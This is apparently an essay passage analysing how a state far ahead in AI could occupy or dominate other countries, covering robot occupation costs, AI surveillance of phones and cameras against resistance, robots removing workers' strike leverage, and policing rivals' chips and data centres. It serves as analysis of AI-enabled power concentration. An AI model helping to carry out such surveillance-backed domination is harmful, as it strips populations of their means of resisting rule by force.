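Cheap automated forces would remove some of the leader's difficulties in occupying a country. American deaths helped turn voters against the war in Vietnam, and a leader that lost only machines would face less of that pressure. Automated forces would also save money. Under a common American planning rule, an occupier needs 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, so holding a country of 40 million people would take 800,000. Keeping one American soldier in Afghanistan cost roughly $1 million a year, and at that rate the whole force would cost $800 billion a year. If a machine could do the same job for $20,000 a year, the total would be $16 billion.

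Resistance movements would also lose some of their sources of strength. North Vietnam got weapons from the Soviet Union and China, and the Taliban had refuge in Pakistan. A leader far ahead of every other state might be able to deter such help. AI that monitored every phone and street camera could make it much harder for fighters to hide among civilians.

Ordinary people have often had some power over occupiers because the occupiers needed them to work. A general strike can make a country much less valuable to an occupier. But if robots run the mines and factories, the AI leader loses little when people strike.

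In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the United States wanted governments that could survive without it, which required local support. Guarding a ministry with robots still wouldn't make its orders legitimate. An AI leader with the same aim might therefore fail too, while one prepared to rule by force indefinitely might not.

Colonial history is less comforting for follower states. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo compared American-owned robot factories in Germany to the mines, plantations and railways that Europeans built in Africa, the Americas and India. Davidson called the comparison chilling. Much of this colonial activity began as peaceful trade, but the Europeans still ended up with most of the gains.

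However, a leader that only wants to stop followers from ever catching up may not need to govern anyone. It could control the sale of advanced chips, watch for large data centres and threaten to destroy any it hadn't approved. The American failures in Vietnam and Afghanistan are weak evidence that this strategy would fail, because it requires neither an occupation nor the consent of the local population.
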